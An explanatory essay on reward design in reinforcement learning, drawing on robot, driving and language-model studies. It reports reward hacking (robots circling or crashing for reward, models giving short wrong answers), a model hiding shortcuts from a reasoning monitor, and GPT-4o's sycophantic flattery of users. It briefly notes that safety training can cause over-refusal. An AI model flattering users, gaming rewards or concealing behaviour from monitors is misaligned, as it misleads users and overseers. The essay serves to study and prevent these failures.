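*Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots* describes an experiment from 2020 with a multiplied reward. The robot arm has four joints, driven by air-powered muscles soft enough to survive violent swings. In the first task, the robot had to return a ball to a chosen point on the table. Its reward for touching the ball was

accuracy = 1 − c × d^(3/4)

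where d is the distance between the landing point and the target, and c is a constant that keeps the result mostly between 0 and 1. In the second task, the robot had to smash, and the researchers multiplied the accuracy by the ball's highest speed after contact.

Multiplying reward terms causes problems when one of them can be negative. If the ball lands so far off target that its accuracy is below zero, a higher speed makes the reward worse. A fast ball off the edge of the racket could then produce a very large penalty, so the researchers set a minimum reward of −0.2. When the racket missed the ball, the reward was minus the closest distance between them, which gave the robot something to learn from before its first contact.

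The robot practised about 15,000 strokes for each task, swinging the real arm at simulated balls. The researchers then tested it with real ones.

| Reward | Balls | Mean speed of return | Balls hit | Balls returned to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 107 | 5 m/s | 96% | 75% |
| Accuracy × speed | 128 | 12 m/s | 77% | 29% |

The smashing robot more than doubled its speed but returned fewer than a third of the balls. The researchers had expected the product to make the robot both fast and precise, since a low value of either factor makes the reward small. But their accuracy term penalizes inaccurate shots only lightly. If the target is 2 m from the racket's starting position, c is 0.5. A ball that lands 1 m from the target, which can easily mean missing the table, then has an accuracy of 0.5 and earns 6 at 12 m/s, while a perfectly placed ball at 5 m/s earns only 5.

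Rewarding speed only when the ball lands on the other side would have removed that incentive. The floor may also have contributed to the lower hit rate. If the distances are in metres, the penalty is 0.05 for missing the ball by 5 cm and up to 0.2 for a wild hit. With only one training run per reward, the experiment can't separate these effects from the difficulty of fast swings.

Later work in air hockey made most of the speed reward conditional on scoring a goal. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster et al., 2024) describes a contest in which one team gave its agent a reward of 10 times the puck's speed after contact, and 2,000 plus 5,000 times the speed for a goal. The agent scored in 52.2% of its attempts, second only to the contest winner's 54.9%.

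This still weights speed heavily. Going from 1 to 2 m/s raises the value of a goal from 7,000 to 12,000, so the agent gains unless its chance of scoring falls by more than 42%. Speed was part of the task, since a goal counted only if the puck entered above a minimum speed. The team reported no results without the speed bonus, so the bonus's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Brevity only for correct answers

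The clearest comparison between lowering a reward's weight and making it conditional comes from language models. Liu and colleagues, whose GDPO method normalises each reward separately, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate length reward of 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the total reward when the length reward has full weight, when its weight is halved, and when it is given only for correct answers.

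| Answer | Equal weights | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity only if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the correctness and length rewards have equal weights, a short wrong answer ties with a long right one. Halving the length weight breaks the tie, but it had little effect on behaviour. On the AIME test, a contest for strong school students, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

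Liu and colleagues explain that any model can write a short answer, so it learns to earn this easier reward first, whatever the reward's weight. In a related run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. With the condition, correctness dipped only slightly at the start and then recovered. The condition also made the weight work as expected, so that lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

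| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, brevity always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, brevity always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but many more answers ran over the length limit. This follows from the formula, because a wrong answer no longer loses reward for being long. On problems the model can't yet solve, the condition removes the pressure to stop thinking early, which may be why accuracy rose most on the hardest test. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is between one and two problems. With GRPO, accuracy rose on AIME but fell slightly on three of the other four tests.

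The designer also has to choose the threshold for the condition. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the primary reward and rewarded brevity only if a program passed every test. A program that passed nine out of ten tests received 0.9 and no brevity reward. A lower threshold would give the model more to learn from, but it would also reward brevity in programs that don't fully work.

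They then added an unconditional reward for running without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests test set fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell on all four test sets, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. A program can run without errors and still solve nothing, so this term could have used a condition too, although running without errors is also a step towards correct code.

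### Stopping one advantage from reversing another

A condition treats all failures alike. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards useful information, because one failed attempt may be better than another. Its method, PAPO, leaves the rewards as they are and changes how the algorithm combines the advantages.

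Suppose a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and, because it is very short, an auxiliary advantage of +1.5. The sum is +1, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. A smaller weight on the auxiliary advantage makes such reversals rarer but can't eliminate them, because the relative size of the two advantages varies between answers.

PAPO adds the advantages when they have the same sign:

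combined = primary + α × auxiliary

where α is a weight. When the signs differ, it uses

combined = primary × (1 − tanh(α × |auxiliary| / |primary|))

(The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) For positive numbers, tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one almost to zero but can't change its sign. With α = 1:

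| Primary advantage | Auxiliary advantage | Sum | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.002 |

The algorithm then normalises the combined values within the group. This can change a value's sign, but it keeps the order, so an answer with a negative primary advantage stays below one with a positive primary advantage.

The rule matters most on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem once in four attempts, with a long answer, and its three wrong answers are short. If correctness and brevity each add 1 to the reward, all four attempts get the same total and the model learns nothing from its one success. With PAPO, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right gives the same numbers. The two methods differ when one of the wrong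 answers is long, because PAPO then ranks the short wrong answers above the long one.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, using both GRPO and PPO. For PPO, they applied the rule at every token and gave the critic two outputs, one for each reward. The table gives averages over six tests, first with the most probable token chosen at each step and then with random sampling.

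| Training | Greedy accuracy | Within limit | Sampled accuracy | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO | 43.6% | 76.9% | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| PPO with PAPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.4% |

PAPO gave the highest accuracy in every comparison. It also kept more answers within the limit with greedy decoding, but fewer with sampling. So, as with the brevity condition, part of the accuracy gain may come from looser control of length.

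In a second experiment, models answered questions using software tools and received more reward for making fewer calls. On the hardest questions, models trained with GDPO averaged 0.52 calls and got 76.9% right, while those trained with GRPO and PAPO averaged 0.71 calls and got 84.9% right. But the GDPO runs appear to have had no correctness condition, so these experiments don't show that PAPO is better than a simple conditioned reward.

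PAPO also fails to limit the auxiliary reward when every answer in a group is wrong, which is where group normalisation does the most harm. The primary advantage is then zero, and the formula adds the auxiliary advantage in full. The final normalisation scales it to full strength, as in the household tasks, where a tiny prediction reward took over. A conditioned reward is zero for every failure, so normalisation has nothing to enlarge. A designer who uses PAPO with groups should also skip any group whose primary rewards are all equal.

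### Gates that starve the task of reward

Making one reward term depend on another can do harm if the wrong term is made conditional. In the brevity experiment, the auxiliary term depended on the primary reward. Some robot rewards instead make the primary reward depend on an auxiliary one.

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, asked language models to write complete training setups for simulated robots, including the rewards. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote programs that ran without errors in nine out of ten attempts at a walking humanoid, but none of them produced a robot that walked. One of its rewards was

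3.5 × tanh(forward speed) × upright × heading + 1.0 × upright + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height − penalties

Here the scores for standing upright and facing forwards gate the reward for progress. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 per step. A robot early in training that stumbles forwards at 0.5 m/s might score 0.5 for posture, 0.7 for heading and 1 for height.

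| Part of the reward | Standing still | Stumbling, with gates | Stumbling, without gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.57 | 1.62 |
| Posture, heading and height | 2.3 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Total before penalties | 2.3 | 2.13 | 3.18 |

The gates remove about two thirds of the reward for progress, so the robot does better by standing still. Without them, even a clumsy step earns more reward than standing still. Each further gate reduces the reward again, so three gates at 0.5 leave only an eighth of it.

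Claude Code's rewards for lifting an object had a similar fault. The robot earned nothing for raising the object until it passed a yes-or-no test for a proper grip. Before that, it earned rewards only for approaching the object and opening its gripper by the right amount. None of the ten attempts succeeded.

Je-Gal and colleagues' own system rewarded the humanoid's forward speed as a separate term, and the humanoid learned to walk in four of ten attempts. The two systems differed in many other ways, and no experiment removed only the gates. The diagnosis is based on reading the failed reward functions, though the arithmetic supports it.

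If posture matters from the start, the designer can add it as a capped term or give the gate a minimum value, such as 0.5. The designer can also train the robot to walk first and introduce the gate later. The table tennis reward avoided the problem because it switched to a distance term whenever the racket missed the ball.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

All the rewards so far set a price on success, in the sense that enough speed or brevity can make up for some loss of it. In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a limit instead. For the ball-striking robot, this could be the fastest shot that hits at least 90% of the time:

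maximise v, subject to p(v) ≥ 0.9

The speed is 6.3 m/s on the original shot, 3.2 m/s on the harder one and 12.6 m/s on the easier one. It changes with the difficulty while the hit rate stays at 90%, which neither a cap nor a condition can achieve with one fixed formula.

A common way to train with such a limit is to maximise

v + λ × (p(v) − 0.9)

and adjust λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. The algorithm raises λ while the hit rate is below 90% and lowers it, but never below zero, while the hit rate is above. On the original shot, λ settles at 31.6. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 for a hit and a speed bonus of 0.032v. On the harder shot the equivalent bonus is 0.063v, and on the easier one 0.016v. The method therefore finds the weight that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

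The limit has to be attainable. If no policy can hit 90% of the time, λ keeps growing until the other goal has almost no influence on training. The limit also holds only on average, so the robot may miss several shots in a row. While λ is changing, the reward the agent learns from changes too.

The humanoid striker whose training limited its penalties at each step is an earlier example, and it scored more goals than the versions with fixed penalty weights. For language models, Yuan and colleagues started from Safe RLHF-V, a method for training models that read images, which uses a multiplier to balance helpfulness against a penalty for unsafe answers. They replaced the multiplier with their tanh rule, treating safety as the primary goal, and report safer answers with competitive helpfulness. A constraint requires the designer to state an acceptable level of risk, but their rule has no setting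 for one.

### Ranking goals in strict order

Lexicographic ordering ranks policies by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. If the first goal is hit rate and the second is speed, a policy with a lower hit rate ranks lower, however fast it is.

A lexicographic rule ranks whole policies, which makes it stricter than making success worth more than the whole auxiliary range. That weighting only ranks every successful episode above every failed one, and the best policy under it can still fail in some episodes.

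Applied literally, a priority rule gives the second goal almost no influence, because two policies rarely tie exactly on the first. The ball-striking robot would shoot at 0 m/s, since any speed lowers its hit rate. The designer therefore needs a tolerance. If hit rates within five percentage points of the best count as equal, the robot shoots at 4.5 m/s. To train it this way, the designer first finds the best attainable hit rate, then maximises speed while keeping the hit rate within five points of that best.

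In the air hockey contest, Liu, Günster and colleagues gave penalty points whenever a robot left the table area, exceeded its joint limits or took too long to compute a move. They sorted the entrants into three classes by these points and used scores only to rank entrants within a class.

| Entrant | Penalty points | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 327.5 | Deployable | 73.8 |
| Kalash Jain | 0 | Deployable | 9.5 |
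| RL3_polimi | 920 | Improvable | 41.0 |

RL3_polimi had the third-highest score overall but ranked below every deployable entrant, including one that scored 9.5. If entrants had been ranked strictly by penalty points instead of being grouped into classes, Kalash Jain, whose agent never scored a goal in the hitting task, would have come first.

The organisers applied this ordering to finished agents, and the teams still had to write ordinary rewards for training. The organisers said the interplay between performance and safety made those rewards hard to design.

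### When the secondary term should overrule the task

So far, the task has taken priority and the auxiliary term has been limited. For collisions, injuries or damage, the designer usually wants avoiding harm to take priority over the task. A robot should abandon a delivery if it can only complete it by running into someone. Capping the collision penalty is unsuitable here, because a task reward larger than the cap would outweigh any amount of harm.

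Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery. A quiet route succeeds 60% of the time, and a route through a crowd succeeds 95% of the time but always involves a collision. If the designer caps the total penalty at 3, the crowded route earns 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 on average and the quiet one earns 6, so the robot takes the crowded route. Once the penalty reaches the cap, hitting more people doesn't reduce the robot's reward any further.

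A larger penalty helps, but the robot still accepts some collision risk in exchange for reward. The crowded route is worth 3.5 more than the quiet one before penalties. With a penalty of 20, the robot takes the crowded route whenever its risk of a collision is below 17.5%. The penalty has to exceed 350 to make the robot avoid a 1% risk. Such rare, extreme values can degrade the critic, as the uncapped speed penalty did for the Pendubot. They can also cause an untrained robot to learn to stand still. A constraint on the collision rate sets the 1% limit directly.

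Another solution is to change which goal is primary. In PAPO's safety experiment, helpfulness could refine the model's behaviour, but it could not turn a negative safety advantage into a positive one. Yuan and colleagues note that a model can also become safer by refusing too much. A designer who puts safety first should therefore measure how often the agent still completes its task.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only in situations that resemble those in training. In the air hockey contest, agents trained with penalties could obey the limits in familiar situations and fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Teams that built the limits into their control software complied better. One team's program, for example, capped any requested joint movement at the robot's maximum speed before carrying it out. When the organisers moved the three best agents to real robots, they added a separate safety layer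 because delays in the real system could make a previously safe movement dangerous.

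## Testing a reward and watching it during training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by imagining a few episodes, good and bad, and calculating the return of each by hand. Every failure should have a lower return than an ordinary success.

### Scoring bad behaviour by hand

Suppose a robot has up to 400 steps to carry a parcel to a door. The draft reward has four terms:

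- 10 for a delivery
- 0.05 times the robot's speed at each step, up to a limit of 0.1 (reached at 2 m/s)
- −0.02 at each step
- −5 for a collision, which ends the episode

The revised reward caps the speed bonus at 3 per episode and doubles the collision penalty. The first two columns show undiscounted returns.

| Episode | Draft | Revised | Revised, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 100 steps at 1 m/s | 13 | 11 | 4.7 |
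| Delivers in 200 steps at 0.5 m/s | 11 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Drops the parcel, reaches the door in 50 steps at 2 m/s | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Circles at 2 m/s for 400 steps | 32 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Crashes at step 5 at 2 m/s | −4.6 | −9.6 | −9.2 |
| Stands still for 400 steps | −8 | −8 | −2.0 |

Under the draft reward, circling earns more than twice as much as delivering, despite the cap on each step. Crashing also earns more than standing still, so a robot that hasn't yet found the door may learn to crash, as in the earlier table of offsets. The revised reward fixes both problems.

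In the last column, where the discount factor is 0.99, dropping the parcel and hurrying to the door earns more than delivering it slowly. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 restores the right order, with returns of 7.4 for the slow delivery and 2.0 for the dropped parcel. The designer should therefore calculate the undiscounted returns to check whether the formula describes the task, and the discounted returns to see what training will favour.

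The most useful comparison is between the worst acceptable success and the failure that earns the most reward. Comparing a failure with the best success would have hidden the problem here, because the fast delivery still earns more reward than the failure.

For a language model, the list of failures should include an empty answer, a wrong answer in perfect format, and an answer that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit. If the algorithm normalises rewards within groups, the designer should also calculate the advantages for a group of failures. In a group of four wrong answers where only the empty one earns a brevity bonus, the empty answer's advantage is 1.73, even if the bonus is tiny.

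These calculations can run as automatic tests whenever someone edits the reward. Je-Gal and colleagues built a related check into their system for designing robot training. When a language model's stated confidence in its list of task parameters is low, a second model checks the list for wrong bounds, inconsistent units and scales, and contradictions. This can catch a speed in the wrong unit, but it doesn't replace comparing returns, because a formula with correct units and sensible bounds can still give more reward for circling than for delivering.

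### Driving rewards that preferred a crash

Published rewards often fail this kind of test. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to calculate returns. They then compared an imagined episode in which the car stays safely parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

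Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, a fault that designers can find without training a car. This can happen when the reward for half a trip's progress is larger than the penalty for the collision.

The other two rewards preferred the parked car, so Knox and colleagues applied a harder test. They asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

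G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each episode. For example, suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100, parking earns 0 and a crash at 5 km leaves a total of −50. The equation gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every success. Those three trips cover 20 km, so the reward approves of driving with one crash every 10 km. To require 100,000 km per crash, the crash would need a return of about −1 million.

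None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 in the United States. Even the most cautious one would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The same equation works for any auxiliary term. It gives the 40% hit rate found earlier for the ball-striking robot, whose bonus is capped at 0.6. If the designer would not accept that rate, the bonus is too large or needs a condition.

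Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach an untrained car never to move, but argue that the designer shouldn't make the final reward lenient just to help early learning. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A designer who does this should run the hand calculations with both the initial and final penalties.

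### What to log

The total reward is a poor guide during training because a gain in one term can hide a loss in another. The log should show each term separately, before and after any cap or floor. It should also show the success rate, episode length and entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are.

According to Knox and colleagues, at least 13 of the 19 driving projects rewarded the car for following a rule of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane. None of the eight they studied closely explicitly separated such terms from the reward for the outcomes the designers wanted. In one case, the designers reported that their car did not take the best line because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track. Plotting each term as a separate curve makes such a conflict easier to see.

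The log for a capped term should include the share of steps or answers that reach the cap, because the term's average doesn't show it. If the cap is 1 and the average is 0.5, every step may score 0.5, or half may score 1 and the rest 0.

With group normalisation, it also helps to know how much of the variation in reward comes from each term. For each group, a term's share of the variance is

share = covariance(term, total) / variance(total)

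The shares of all the terms add up to 1. For the four answers from the section on normalisation, with auxiliary rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the auxiliary term's share is 100% if all four fail. If the first two succeed and earn 1 each, its share is −3%. The share is negative because the failures earned the larger auxiliary rewards, so the term worked slightly against success.

Averaging rewards over a batch hides this difference, so the log should include the proportion of groups in which the auxiliary term supplies more than half of the variance. Wang notes that such a monitor was possible in the household-task experiments, but the runs recorded only batch averages. If the algorithm normalises individual steps, as it did in those experiments, the calculation should use steps too.

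The share of groups without a success is a simpler substitute. In Wang's healthy runs, it fell to about 25% as the agents improved, but it rose to 100% in collapsing runs. It is less useful in tasks with partial credit, such as the simulated shop, where few groups fail completely.

Variance shares show which term drives the updates, but not which habits the model learns from them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a particular trait more common.

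### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning is a total reward that rises while task success falls. Other patterns have more than one explanation:

| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no step reaches the cap | The agent doesn't need that much speed or brevity | The cap is too high to restrain the agent |
| Almost every step reaches the cap | The agent has met the secondary preference | The term has become a constant bonus for staying in the episode |
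| Episodes grow longer | The agent survives longer or attempts harder tasks | It is stalling or circling to collect reward |
| Episodes grow shorter | The agent finishes sooner | It is crashing early or giving empty answers |

When nearly all of a language model's answers earn the full brevity bonus, the success rate on the task usually shows why. If the success rate is steady, the cap is working as intended. If it is falling, the model may have shortened its answers at the expense of accuracy.

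These measures are more useful when split by outcome. If successful episodes get shorter while failed ones get longer, the average length may not change, even though the robot has begun to stall whenever it can't find the door.

Success rates measured over few episodes are noisy. Wang tested the agents on 32 episodes every five training steps. With a true success rate of 50%, a test of that size has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so one bad result is weak evidence that the agents have gotten worse. A fall over several tests in a row is much stronger evidence.

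### Wang's early-warning rule

Wang combined several of these signs into an alarm for the household tasks, where a small prediction reward had destroyed the agents' ability to finish anything. The alarm goes off once a run has met three conditions:

1. Entropy has declined.
2. The accuracy of the agent's predictions has reached 95%.
3. Episode length has reached 95% of the limit, which was 50 steps.

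The conditions don't have to begin at the same moment, because the signs tend to appear one after another.

Wang set the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the rule to 14 others. Three of these collapsed, and the rule flagged all three in advance. The warning came 73 training steps before collapse in a run with groups of eight, 53 steps before in one with a prediction weight of 0.01, and 13 steps before in one with groups of sixteen. Wang dated each collapse to the first test in a sustained period of success at or below 6.5%. A full run of 150 steps took 18 to 24 hours, so the warnings came between about two hours and half a day before collapse.

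The rule raised an alarm for one of the 11 runs that hadn't collapsed, the one in which the agent was rewarded for stating high confidence. That agent did somewhat worse in the later, larger test than agents without the reward, but the difference is within the test's uncertainty, so it isn't clear whether the alarm was false.

Watching entropy alone would have caused more false alarms. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.095 because the agent had become good at the task and no longer needed to vary its actions. In another, it fell to 0.094 while prediction accuracy was declining. In a third, it reached 0.04 shortly before success jumped from 28% to 59%, so stopping that run because of low entropy would have prevented its best improvement.

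The evidence for the rule is still limited. Two of the 11 healthy runs helped persuade Wang that entropy alone was not enough, so they weren't independent tests. Several runs collapsed after the evaluation date, and Wang never scored them. The rule also doesn't cover the collapses of the larger model that trained directly on correct predictions. In one, responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per step, but episode length did not stay at the limit, so the third condition didn't apply.

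For other rewards, the designer would need new thresholds and perhaps new conditions. With a brevity bonus, for example, the third condition might be that answers have become unusually short. The designer can still apply the principle of requiring several signs together, including one that shows the auxiliary term is close to its maximum.

Wang's agents never recovered after they collapsed, even once the cause was gone. A training program should therefore save copies of the model often enough that the designer can respond to an alarm by going back to a copy from before the decline. Wang did not test whether restarting from such a copy with a corrected reward would work.

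### Testing the trained agent

If the trained agent behaves badly, the fault may be in the reward or in the learning. The designer can tell which by comparing the agent's return with the hand-calculated return of a good episode. Under the draft reward, a parcel robot that circles earns 32, while a good delivery earns 13, so the reward is at fault. A robot that stands still earns −8, less than it would earn by delivering, so it has failed to learn the behavior that the reward favors, although the reward may have made delivery hard to learn.

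For subtler faults, Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer take a recording of the bad behaviour, change as little as possible to remove it, and compare the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For instance, if a car cuts across a corner, the designer would compare that drive with a copy in which only the corner is corrected.

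This diagnosis requires both the return and an independent measure of performance. Most of the driving papers with rules of thumb in the reward compared policies only on measures other than return, such as collisions, so readers could not tell whether crashing had earned the cars a high return.

The next test is to retrain with different caps and weights to see which setting controls the robot's behaviour. On the original ball-striking shot, with a bonus of 0.1v capped at 6 m/s, moving the cap to 3 m/s lowers the best speed to 3 m/s. Halving the weight while keeping the cap at 6 m/s leaves the best speed unchanged. On the harder shot, the best speed is 5 m/s, which is below the cap. Raising the cap to 8 m/s has no effect, but halving the weight lowers the best speed to 2.5 m/s.

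The sweep should include training without the term at all, since trying different caps can't reveal that the agent does best without it.

Small differences in a sweep may be due to chance. In Wang's healthy runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the random seed shifted the success rate by 4 to 17 percentage points. One larger model scored 32.8% on the small tests during training and 45.0% when Wang retested it on 140 episodes. A sweep with one run per setting can reveal a collapse, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two caps whose results differ by a few points.

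Repeated tuning risks fitting the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer after settling on a reward, which gives the agent more time to find a fault that the shorter tuning runs missed. They also warn that comparing algorithms on such a reward favours the one used to tune it. They accept trial and error for terms that only guide learning, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of the task.

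A designer can reduce this risk by holding back some tasks and random seeds for a final test. Someone judging a published reward also needs the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the duration of a step, since all three affect how much an auxiliary term can add. Only one of the ten driving papers in the detailed study stated all three along with the reward function.

An improving reward term does not prove that behaviour has improved, so the final judgement should rest on something the agent was not trained to increase, such as parcels that arrive undamaged or answers that experts find correct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, and words linked to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But the share of shortcuts the model took without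 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward term.

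OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

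Adding a term can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight on the primary reward. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, the primary reward has to give the candid answer a larger advantage to compensate.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive user results and released it.

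The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it measured some of the same things as the reward. OpenAI's trials of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, argues that both the ratings and the trials push models towards sycophancy.

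The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then changed its review process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and to publish the known limitations of each update.

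### Would a cap have helped?

OpenAI's account gives no weights or formula for combining the signals, and it doesn't mention a cap. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and that the total is the primary reward plus a weight times the predicted approval of users:

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval | Total, weight 0.1 | Total, weight 0.2 | Weight 0.2, approval capped at 0.6 |
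|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flattering | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

At the higher weight, the flattering answer gets the larger total reward without the cap and the smaller one with it. So a cap could have helped if the primary reward scored flattery lower and the approval term was merely too strong. But if the primary reward rates both answers at 0.80, the flattering one still scores higher, at 0.92 with the cap, because the cap limits how much approval can outweigh other goals but doesn't make the primary reward penalise flattery.

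If the training algorithm normalised each signal separately, it could have enlarged a capped term again. A signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may already have had natural limits, but its range could still have been too large compared with the primary reward.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, not only the approval term, may have contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Capping the short-term signal would not have made training account for those changes.

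To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train three versions of the same model, one with the approval term capped, one with a lower weight on that term and one without it, then measure sycophancy in each. Its account reports no such comparison.
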